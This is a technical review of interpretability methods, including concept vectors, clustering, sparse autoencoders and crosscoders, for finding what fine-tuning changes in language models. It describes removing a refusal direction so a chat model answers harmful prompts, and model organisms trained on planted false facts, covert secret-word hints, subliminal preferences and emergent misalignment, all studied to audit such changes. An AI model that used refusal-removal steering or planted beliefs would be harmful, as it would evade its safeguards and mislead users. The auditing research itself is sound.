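To compare a fine-tuned model with its base, the analyst has to locate the concept separately in each model and find an output that both produce, as in a removal test. For two chat models, the log-probability of a particular answer can serve as the class score.

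### How TCAV scores mislead

The concept examples may have something in common besides the concept. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three matches were pinstripes, evidently because the vector had picked up business clothes. Small changes to the concept examples can also shift scores substantially, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026). Matched pairs that differ only in the concept help here, as they do for probes.

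*ICON decomposition* also notes that a concept's score includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes praise for the acting, the second encodes the length of the review, and most examples of praise come from long reviews. The concept vector for praise might then be (0.6, 0.8). If the class score depends only on length, the gradient is (0, 1) for every review, and its dot product with the concept vector is 0.8. TCAV therefore gives praise the maximum score of 1, although praise has no effect. If the examples were balanced for length, the concept vector would be (1, 0) and the dot product would be zero.

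Kim and colleagues suggest separating related concepts, such as stripes and dots, by training the classifier on examples of one against examples of the other, instead of against random examples. This shows only the effect of moving from one concept towards the other.

The TCAV score also leaves out the size of each effect. If the three positive values in the example were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, but the average effect would fall from 0.52 to −0.19. This is a particular problem for studying fine-tuning, because training could make the class score ten times more sensitive to a concept without changing any signs, and the TCAV score would stay the same. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the average of S(x) alongside the score, if they first put the two models' class scores and activations on comparable scales.

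Counting signs makes the score unstable as well. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that adding random examples reduced the variance of TCAV scores at first, but the variance often levelled off. The paper suggests that some inputs are so close to zero that tiny changes in the vector flip their signs. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth scores, so the contribution of an input near zero no longer jumps from 0 to 1.

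Scores for the same concept can contradict each other across layers. In one data set in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The paper speculates that the vectors represent different components of the same concept. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers. The analyst should therefore choose the layer in advance or report the results for all layers.

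### Grouping activations without choosing a concept

TCAV can score only the concepts researchers choose to test, so it can miss unexpected ones that fine-tuning may produce. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts by clustering the activations of individual words. They define a concept as a meaningful group of words, which may share a meaning, a grammatical role or just a spelling pattern.

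The algorithm starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. At each step, it chooses the merger that least increases the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and averages μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Suppose four activations lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7. Merging 0 with 1 adds 0.5 to the total squared distance between the points and their cluster means, and merging 5 with 7 adds 2. Merging the two pairs would add 30.25, so stopping at two clusters gives the natural grouping. The analyst has to choose when to stop, and Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer.

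Clustering 200,000 vectors this way takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, so they used only about 210,000 words in context from news articles. To keep the number this low, they left out grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times.

They compared the clusters with categories that linguists use, and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to the category. In BERT's last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the part-of-speech figure to 50%. Clusters of words that share a string of letters were most common in the initial word vectors. Grammatical categories matched mainly in the middle and upper layers, while categories from a dictionary of word meanings matched best in the initial vectors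 and lower layers.

A cluster that matches no standard category may still be meaningful. Three people examined 279 random clusters from the last layer and judged 87% of them meaningful. Some were finer than the standard categories: decimal numbers, for instance, were split into percentages and amounts of money. Another cluster grouped words for female relatives, such as "Granny", with "housekeeper" and "Maid". An analyst probing for parts of speech would not have found this association. Clustering cannot show whether the association affects BERT's predictions.

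### How clusters change under fine-tuning

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, applied the same algorithm before and after fine-tuning. They studied BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, detect hate speech or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the same text through both versions of each model and grouped each layer's representations into 600 clusters. Using 1,000 clusters gave similar patterns.

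To match a cluster A with a cluster B, they computed

overlap(A, B) = (number of words in A that are also in B) / (number of words in A)

and required at least 95%. They considered only clusters with more than five different words, because tiny clusters match too easily. A cluster containing only "bad" and "worse", for example, would count as a perfect match for adjectives.

The overlap depends on the order of the two clusters. If all 20 words in A are among the 200 words in B, overlap(A, B) is 100% but overlap(B, A) is 10%. So if fine-tuning merged ten old clusters into one, each old cluster would still have a perfect match. Computing the overlap in both directions would reveal the merger.

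After fine-tuning on film reviews, the lower layers shared the most clusters with the base model, and the overlap almost disappeared towards the top. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlapped. Durrani and colleagues suggest that ALBERT changes more because all its layers share the same weights. The overall pattern broadly fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning changes a model's upper layers most.

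They also conclude that every layer changes substantially, since even the lower layers do not match completely. This is less convincing because a small change in the activations can alter an early merger, which then affects the later ones. Even in the initial word vectors, before the text passes through any layer, only 52% of clusters matched for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Clustering a slightly perturbed copy of the base model would show how much mismatch the algorithm produces without any fine-tuning.

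Fewer clusters matched linguistic categories after fine-tuning on film reviews:

| Model | Parts of speech | Semantic categories | Phrase types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 17.6% | 23.5% | 27.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 11.2% | 17.0% | 21.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 20.6% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 15.1% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

These figures cover all layers, but the losses were concentrated near the top, where fewer than 5% of the fine-tuned BERT's clusters still matched a part of speech. Durrani and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging. More than 80% of the clusters in its final layers matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the base model. The change therefore depends on the fine-tuning task, not just on further training.

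The film-review results do not show that the models lost information about parts of speech. Clustering groups activations by their largest differences, while a linear probe can use a much smaller one. Suppose nouns and verbs differ by 2 in one coordinate, and fine-tuning adds a difference of 20 between favourable and unfavourable reviews in another. Dividing the activations into two clusters will then separate them by sentiment, but a probe can still distinguish nouns from verbs as easily as before.

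Sentiment came to dominate the upper layers after fine-tuning on film reviews. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters the same way. The base models had neither kind, but after fine-tuning both appeared in the upper layers, and in ALBERT from layer 3 onwards. The hate speech task gave similar results. No such clusters appeared for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. That task depends on how two sentences relate, which groups of single words may not capture.

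This is good evidence that fine-tuning reorganised the activations around the labels. But the models may not have built concepts of positive and negative words, because attention can spread a sentence's overall sentiment to every word in it. The clustered text was also the text used for fine-tuning, so the models may have memorised some of the labels. New reviews would be a stricter test.

To test whether the clusters matter for predictions, Durrani and colleagues added words from them to the start of other sentences. Words from the five most effective negative clusters in the last layer changed 43% of BERT's positive predictions to negative. In the ALBERT hate-speech model, words from toxic clusters changed 92% of non-toxic predictions, but words from non-toxic clusters never changed a toxic one. These models clearly respond to individual words. To show that the clusters identify especially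 influential words, the researchers would also have needed to test words from neutral clusters and obviously negative words chosen without clustering. Even then, they would be testing the effect of words in the input rather than the encoding inside the model.

Clusters of this kind also appear in decoder models. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 67% of last-layer clusters in a Llama 2 chat model consisted of either positive or negative sentences. Finding out what chat training added would also require the same figure for the pre-trained model.

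### Concepts as curved regions

Directions and averages describe some groups of activations poorly. For example, if the activations for the twelve months formed a ring, their average would lie in the empty centre. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a densely populated region of any shape, which they call a manifold.

They take 100,000 tokens from 5,000 English Wikipedia sentences and process each layer separately. The UMAP algorithm reduces each activation to 50 numbers while trying to keep close neighbours close. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then finds dense groups of at least 50 tokens and leaves tokens in sparse regions unassigned. It can find a ring-shaped cluster because every point on the ring has neighbours nearby. Each token gets a membership score between 0 and 1 for each cluster. Typically only 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster,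 and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones, so the method leaves out much of what a model encodes.

To compare two models, Specht and colleagues test whether the same pairs of tokens belong together in both. If P(i, c) is the membership of token i in cluster c, the similarity of tokens i and j is

s(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P(i, c) − P(j, c)|

The alignment score is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two models' values of s(i, j) over all pairs. Suppose a base model groups four tokens as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the fine-tuned model groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The two groupings match on three of the six pairs, so the alignment is 0.5.

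Specht and colleagues applied this method to Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released the model after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model most. Reinforcement learning changed it little, with an alignment of about 0.85 to 0.86 between the last two versions in most layers. Because alignment stayed above 0.8 in every comparison, Specht and colleagues infer that most concepts form in pre-training and that fine-tuning modifies them only moderately.

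A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because unrelated clusterings can also score well. The formula gives two unassigned tokens a similarity of 1, as if they shared a cluster. If 45% of tokens belong fully to one of many small clusters and the rest to none, two clusterings that assign tokens independently will score about 0.63. Partial memberships would change this figure, but the baseline is still well above zero. The highest achievable score is probably below 1, since running the method twice on the same model with different random seeds may not give identical clusters. Measuring both the baseline and this maximum would make the scores much easier to interpret.

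For most pairs of versions, alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15 and recovered only after about layer 22. The drop was sharpest in comparisons with the base model. Specht and colleagues suggest that layer 14 is particularly important for the behaviour that fine-tuning changes, but they did not test this by intervening on that layer.

They examined the drop by pairing individual clusters, using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance and can leave clusters unpaired. Between the supervised and preference-tuned versions, the pairs at layer 14 were sensible, such as "Month names" with "Month names". At layer 15, more clusters were unpaired, and one of the closest pairs was "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". Some of the closest pairs between the base model and the final version were also odd, including "Punctuation markers" with "Month names"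 at layer 16.

The distance used for this pairing cannot establish that two clusters contain the same tokens. It checks, for every pair of tokens, whether both clusters separate them to the same degree. Small clusters agree on almost every pair because nearly all tokens lie outside both. Two clusters of 50 tokens each, with full memberships and no token in common, would have a distance of about 0.001. For clusters of 200 tokens, it would be about 0.004. The pairings include distances as high as 0.0049, so some matched clusters may share no tokens at all. A better measure would be the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in either, which is zero when the clusters have nothing in common. (A single sparse dictionary trained on both models avoids this matching step.)

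The choice of text also limits what the comparison can find. Wikipedia sentences contain few requests that an assistant should refuse, so a "harmful request" concept created by fine-tuning might not form a dense region. An analyst studying a chat model should cluster conversations as well.

### Labelling the clusters and checking the labels

Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators label each cluster from a list of its words and the sentences they came from, followed by a consolidation step to settle disagreements. They report substantial agreement on whether a cluster is meaningful, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). But this figure compares each annotator's answers with the consolidated answer, which those answers helped determine, so agreement between the annotators was probably lower.

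Automatically matching clusters to known categories takes less work than human interpretation, but it cannot label concepts outside those categories, and the software that assigns the categories makes errors. *ConceptX* (2022) combines the two approaches by attaching automatic labels to clusters where they fit and having people interpret the rest.

Language models now do much of the labelling. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compared human and model-written labels for 500 clusters and found that the model's labels were often more consistent and expressive, though an expressive label can still be wrong. Specht and colleagues had a single model write each label from up to 20 frequent tokens, four passages and the most likely next tokens, and they treat the labels as hypotheses. The pairing of "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols" could therefore reflect a labelling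 error rather than a bad match.

A label should let someone predict which other tokens belong to the cluster. To test this, the analyst can set aside some of the cluster's tokens before labelling, mix them with tokens from neighbouring clusters, and ask a second person or model to pick them out using only the label. A vague label such as "Common English words" would probably fail. When comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, the analyst should hide which model each cluster came from, so that labellers don't find the expected change because they are looking for it. Adding clusters from a network with random weights would show how often labellers find meaning in groups that training did not create.

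## Comparing two models through a shared dictionary of features

Clustering assigns each activation to at most one group, but an activation usually encodes many properties. For example, the activation at the end of a French request for a bomb recipe may encode that the text is in French, that it is about bombs and that somebody is asking for instructions. Dictionary methods describe an activation as a sum of several features, each with its own direction. If two models share one dictionary, the analyst can look for features that only one of them has.

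### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features chosen out of many. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version. For an activation x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second line multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionaries of Galichin and colleagues have 65,536 features, of which 100 can be active at once.

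Suppose activations have two coordinates, the three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one feature can be active at a time. The constants are zero, and a feature's strength is the dot product of the activation with its direction. For the activation (3, 4), the strengths are 3, 4 and 5, so the autoencoder keeps the third feature and rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) exactly. For (3, 3), the strengths are 3, 3 and 4.2, so it keeps the third feature again and rebuilds (2.52, 3.36), which leaves 2% of the activation's squared length unexplained.

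This dictionary has more features than the activation has coordinates, because researchers suspect that language models also encode more concepts than their activations have coordinates. A model can do this as long as few concepts are active at once. Training gives each feature a direction but no name, so the analyst labels it by reading the passages on which it is most active. The label needs the same checks as a label for a cluster.

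### Using the base model's dictionary on the chat model

The simplest way to compare two models is to train a dictionary on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one, much as one would with a frozen probe. Tsatsos describes an early test from 2024 in which Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstructions, then measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of it, and a dictionary trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

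Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test on six newer pairs of models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They measured the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction left unexplained. Switching from web text to conversations raised this by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The chat-model dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much text, so the gap might be wider with equal training.

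Galichin and colleagues propose that a base model's dictionary transfers well to the chat model because of feature drift, in which the old features remain but become active on different inputs. The dictionary might also transfer well because chat training barely changes the activations, so they tested their explanation on tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

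These figures fit the explanation but are hard to judge. Choosing tokens where the models differ most makes the error look small relative to that difference. Adding a little random noise to an activation would also switch some features on or off, and without measuring this effect we don't know how much of the turnover comes from fine-tuning.

Their study of refusal is more informative. In Gemma-2-2B, they looked for features from the base dictionary that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They took the top 64 features from each search and combined them to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. They then removed the combined direction while the chat model answered harmful prompts, and added it while the model answered harmless ones:

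| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before removal, all the answers to harmful prompts were safe. The two lists shared only 5 of their 64 features, so chat training evidently changed which old features respond to a harmful request, and this change matters for refusal. But a cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could include something new, so the study does not establish that chat training mainly recombines old concepts.

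A base dictionary is also unsuited to finding new concepts, because it has features only for what the base model encodes. Anything else ends up in the reconstruction error or in a misleading mixture of old features.

### One encoder, two decoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models together. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, credit Lindsey and colleagues (2024) with introducing it. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations, h_base and h_ft, at the same layer and token. The encoder converts the pair into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. In the design that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delta-Crosscoder*, the crosscoder passes each model's activation through a separate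 encoder matrix, averages the two results and keeps only the largest values.

Each feature has one direction for each model, which we can call uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the fine-tuned one. Leaving out constants, the two reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ uⱼ and ĥ_ft = Σⱼ fⱼ vⱼ

The original version trains the encoder and both decoders together to minimise

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

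The first two terms penalise poor reconstructions. The third, an L1 penalty, favours solutions with few active features, and λ sets its strength.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, training should shrink uⱼ towards zero. Analysts therefore compare the lengths, or norms, of the two directions:

R = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖)]

Suppose a feature's norm is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned one. Dividing the difference, 0.8, by the larger norm gives 0.89. Adding 1 and halving the result gives an R of about 0.94. Equal norms give an R of 0.5. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is below 0.1, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only feature's norm in the base model can therefore be up to a fifth of its norm in the chat model.

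Kassem and colleagues instead divide one norm by the sum of both, which would give the fine-tuned model a score of 0.9 in this example. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Neither score detects rotation, because two directions can have equal norms and still point different ways. The analyst can check for rotation by computing the cosine between uⱼ and vⱼ.

### Two ways a shared feature can look new

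Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look chat-only when both models encode it.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and the feature's strength is 1 whenever the concept is present. For each model, if the true length is a and the decoder uses length d, the loss is (a − d)² + λd. The best choice is d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat decoder gets a length of 0.7 and the base decoder gets zero. R is then exactly 1, although the true lengths would give 0.85, which is below the cut-off for a chat-only feature.

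The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses a base-only feature and a chat-only feature for a concept that the models share. A single shared feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 2λ. A base-only and a chat-only feature that are always active together, with the same strength and directions, incur λ each and give the same reconstructions, so the training objective doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

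Their test for these problems, latent scaling, asks how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They find the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ vⱼ − h_base‖²

over many tokens, do the same with the chat model's activations, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, they apply the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions and to its errors. After complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the base model's error. After latent decoupling, it is in the base model's reconstruction, where other features have supplied it.

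The remedy is to drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of active features directly. BatchTopK keeps the nk largest feature activations across a batch of n inputs, so an average of k features are active per input. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the base decoder's norm towards zero, and a concept duplicated across two features uses two of the nk activations when one would be enough.

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked chat-only, but latent scaling showed that most of them were not specific to the chat model. Most of the features that looked chat-only in the BatchTopK crosscoder were in fact specific to the chat model. The L1 crosscoder also gave misleading results with chat models from the Llama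 3 family and with models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge.

### What chat training changed in Gemma

To test whether the features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the ordinary chat model's on 512 conversations, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

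Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine scored tokens. Among the 3,176 features with the highest R in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap on those nine tokens, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other, but the features ranked highest by latent scaling had nearly as much effect as the BatchTopK features.

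Several of the chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to prejudice, with an activation of 48 on a statement of dislike for French people and zero on a question about building a bomb. A third responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a joke, or instructions about the length of the answer.

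The causal test edited about 1,600 features at a time, so it supports a claim about the group but does not show that any one of these concepts affects the output. Testing a single feature would require adding or removing that feature alone.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's activations only at these markers and adding the more chat-specific half of the features brought the predictions about equally close to the chat model's when each was done separately. Comparing the two models only on ordinary prose would miss much of what chat training changed.

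A chat-only feature may represent a concept that the base model already had. Suppose the base model has a feature for danger that is active in news reports, and chat training makes the same feature active at the end of harmful requests. There, only the chat model's activations contain it, so the crosscoder may learn a separate chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this kind of shift from a concept learned in chat training. The refusal features found by Galichin and colleagues suggest that such shifts happen. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses crosscoders and concludes that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses features specific to the base model.

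### Finding a narrow change

Fine-tuning on one small topic is harder to analyse this way. If a new feature is active on very few tokens, leaving it out barely raises the average reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its limited capacity on common features that both models share. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for such cases, making three main changes to the ordinary crosscoder.

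It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for the others, though it allows fewer of the others to be active at once. It also adds a term to the loss that requires the second group to predict the difference between the models:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ (vⱼ − uⱼ)‖², where the sum leaves out the shared features

Finally, the training text includes 200,000 answers to general prompts, half written by each model. Both models process every answer, so the crosscoder learns from text where the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear. The team also included the fine-tuning data when it was available. Leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference, which matters because outside analysts often don't have this data.

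They tried the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two, including a version of the cake-baking model, had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training on apparently unrelated numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and had become harmful more generally, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

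For each model, the team took the three features with the most extreme norm ratios, steered with them, and read the texts on which they were most active. They counted a success if at least one feature passed these checks:

| Method | Successes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, budget of 200 | 4 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, budget of 400 | 4 |

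(The description of the results names five successes for the budget of 200, so that entry may be too low.)

In the cake-baking model, the main feature was most active on words such as "cake", "temperature" and "450". Adding its direction made the model bring up baking in reply to unrelated questions. Adding the direction to the base model made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denies. Adding the direction of a feature from the emergent-misalignment models made the base models give harmful answers. These results suggest that the later layers of the base models could already respond to such directions, though the usual caveat about steering with large vectors applies.

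The results were less clear than a score of ten out of ten implies. The features for the cat preference had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model they increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The false-positive rate of 0% that the team reports is actually a miss rate, because the team counted the models for which a method found nothing. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three features had the expected effect, so an analyst should expect to test several candidates for each useful one.

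To check whether the method finds differences that don't exist, the team ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the norm ratios for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because there was no difference to misread. A harder test would compare the base model with a version fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text, which would show how many features stand out after training that teaches nothing of interest.

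### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, so the two models don't need to have the same coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. The models split text into different tokens, so the team first matched up stretches of text, then trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

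Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary has three fixed parts: features for model A, features for model B, and shared features. They force the decoder norm of an A feature to be zero in model B. In a main version of the Llama–Qwen comparison, 5% of the features were exclusive to one model. When they tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

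Norms can't show whether a feature is exclusive here, because the fixed partition sets every exclusive feature's norm to zero in the other model. The team therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. If the effects were very different, the feature counted as highly exclusive. Features from the fixed partitions received the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. But a poor linear map could also produce a high score, particularly for rare concepts that contribute little to the map's training.

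The features that the partitioned crosscoder found include alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, belief in American exceptionalism in Llama, and refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Steering with these features changed the models' outputs accordingly. For example, steering along one direction turned Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics about China on or off. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad Chinese Communist Party feature, while the partitioned one found several narrower ones.

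Comparing separately trained models, such as Llama and Qwen, can be useful when a developer withholds the base model, but it can't isolate what a model learned from fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, pre-training data and every later stage of training, and any of these differences could explain why a feature appears in only one of them.

### Sparse features against ordinary probes

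The main objection to dictionary methods is that their features may not be the units the model uses. Training choices affect which features appear. Barez and colleagues list known failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the random seed, duplicate features, and concepts that split into several features. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, two crosscoders accounted for the same share of the difference between the models but differed in which features they marked as new. An analyst should at least retrain the dictionary with another seed and check whether the feature of interest reappears.

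Dictionaries also leave out part of each activation, called the reconstruction error. Over whole answers, the chat model's reconstruction error contributed at least as much to its distinctive predictions as the crosscoder's features did, though the features contributed much more on the first few tokens. If an analyst finds no feature for deception, for example, the model might still encode it in the reconstruction error.

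Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when they use sparse features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 tasks with two possible labels, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their sparse probes used only the features, typically 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these with methods that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

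The team simulated an analyst who tries every available method on each task and picks the one with the best validation score. They then tested whether adding sparse probes to the analyst's options improved results on the test set. With plenty of balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, the analyst chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without sparse probes.

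Sparse features seemed more likely to help when the data were poor, so the team also tried as few as two training examples and classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5. Sparse features gave no meaningful average gain in either case. Sparse probes also did not beat logistic regression when the team randomly changed up to half the training labels. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance in language, sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression.

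The autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so the features could only have made the label easier to extract, and in these tests they did not do so reliably. An ordinary probe is the better first choice for an analyst who already has a concept and labelled examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether sparse features help with other tasks. The strongest reply to their results is that a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that comparing models without labels can reveal behaviour that existing tests don't cover. The feature for questions about Gemma's own experiences is a good example, since few analysts would have created a data set that distinguishes "When were you scared?" from "When are people scared?"

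The evidence for this advantage is limited. Kassem and colleagues already knew what each of their ten models had learned when they judged the features. They also gave example texts and steered answers to a separate language model, which had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its guesses were about as good as the best published results for a simpler method based on average activation differences, but worse on the cat preference. Clustering can also suggest unexpected concepts, and none of these studies compares it with a crosscoder on the same pair of models.

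A feature that looks interesting is best treated as a hypothesis to test with ordinary probes and edits in both models.

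## Reading a fine-tune from model differences, and testing the readings on planted behaviours

Training a crosscoder can take 100 million pairs of activations. Researchers can compare the two models with far less compute by running the same text through both, subtracting one set of activations from the other and averaging the differences. For many of the fine-tuned models used in experiments, the average difference reveals the subject of the training data, even when the text is unrelated to that subject.

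Most of the evidence comes from model organisms. Researchers can check a method's answers against the behaviour they planted, but these models may be much easier to read than models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. A method's score also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the organism.

### The average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a separate paper from their crosscoder study, call this method the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 passages of web text through both models and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position j, they compute

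δⱼ = average over all passages of (h_ft − h_base)

where h_ft and h_base are the two models' activations at that position. Averaging cancels changes that vary from passage to passage. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activations for three passages by (2, 1), (2, −3) and (2, 2). The average is (2, 0), so only the part common to all three remains. The method can therefore detect only what fine-tuning adds to the activations whatever the text is about.

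The team turns δ into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final step to δ, as if it came from the last layer, to score every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope scales δ and inserts it into the model while the model processes a prompt that repeats words in pairs. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever δ encodes. Patchscope worked better. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

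They also steer the fine-tuned model with δ, adding a multiple of it at every position while the model answers 20 unrelated requests. A language model searches for the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent. When steered, a model trained to love cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

### An agent's guesses about 33 models

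To test whether these readings help an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty, including versions of the cake-baking model, had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. The 33 models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

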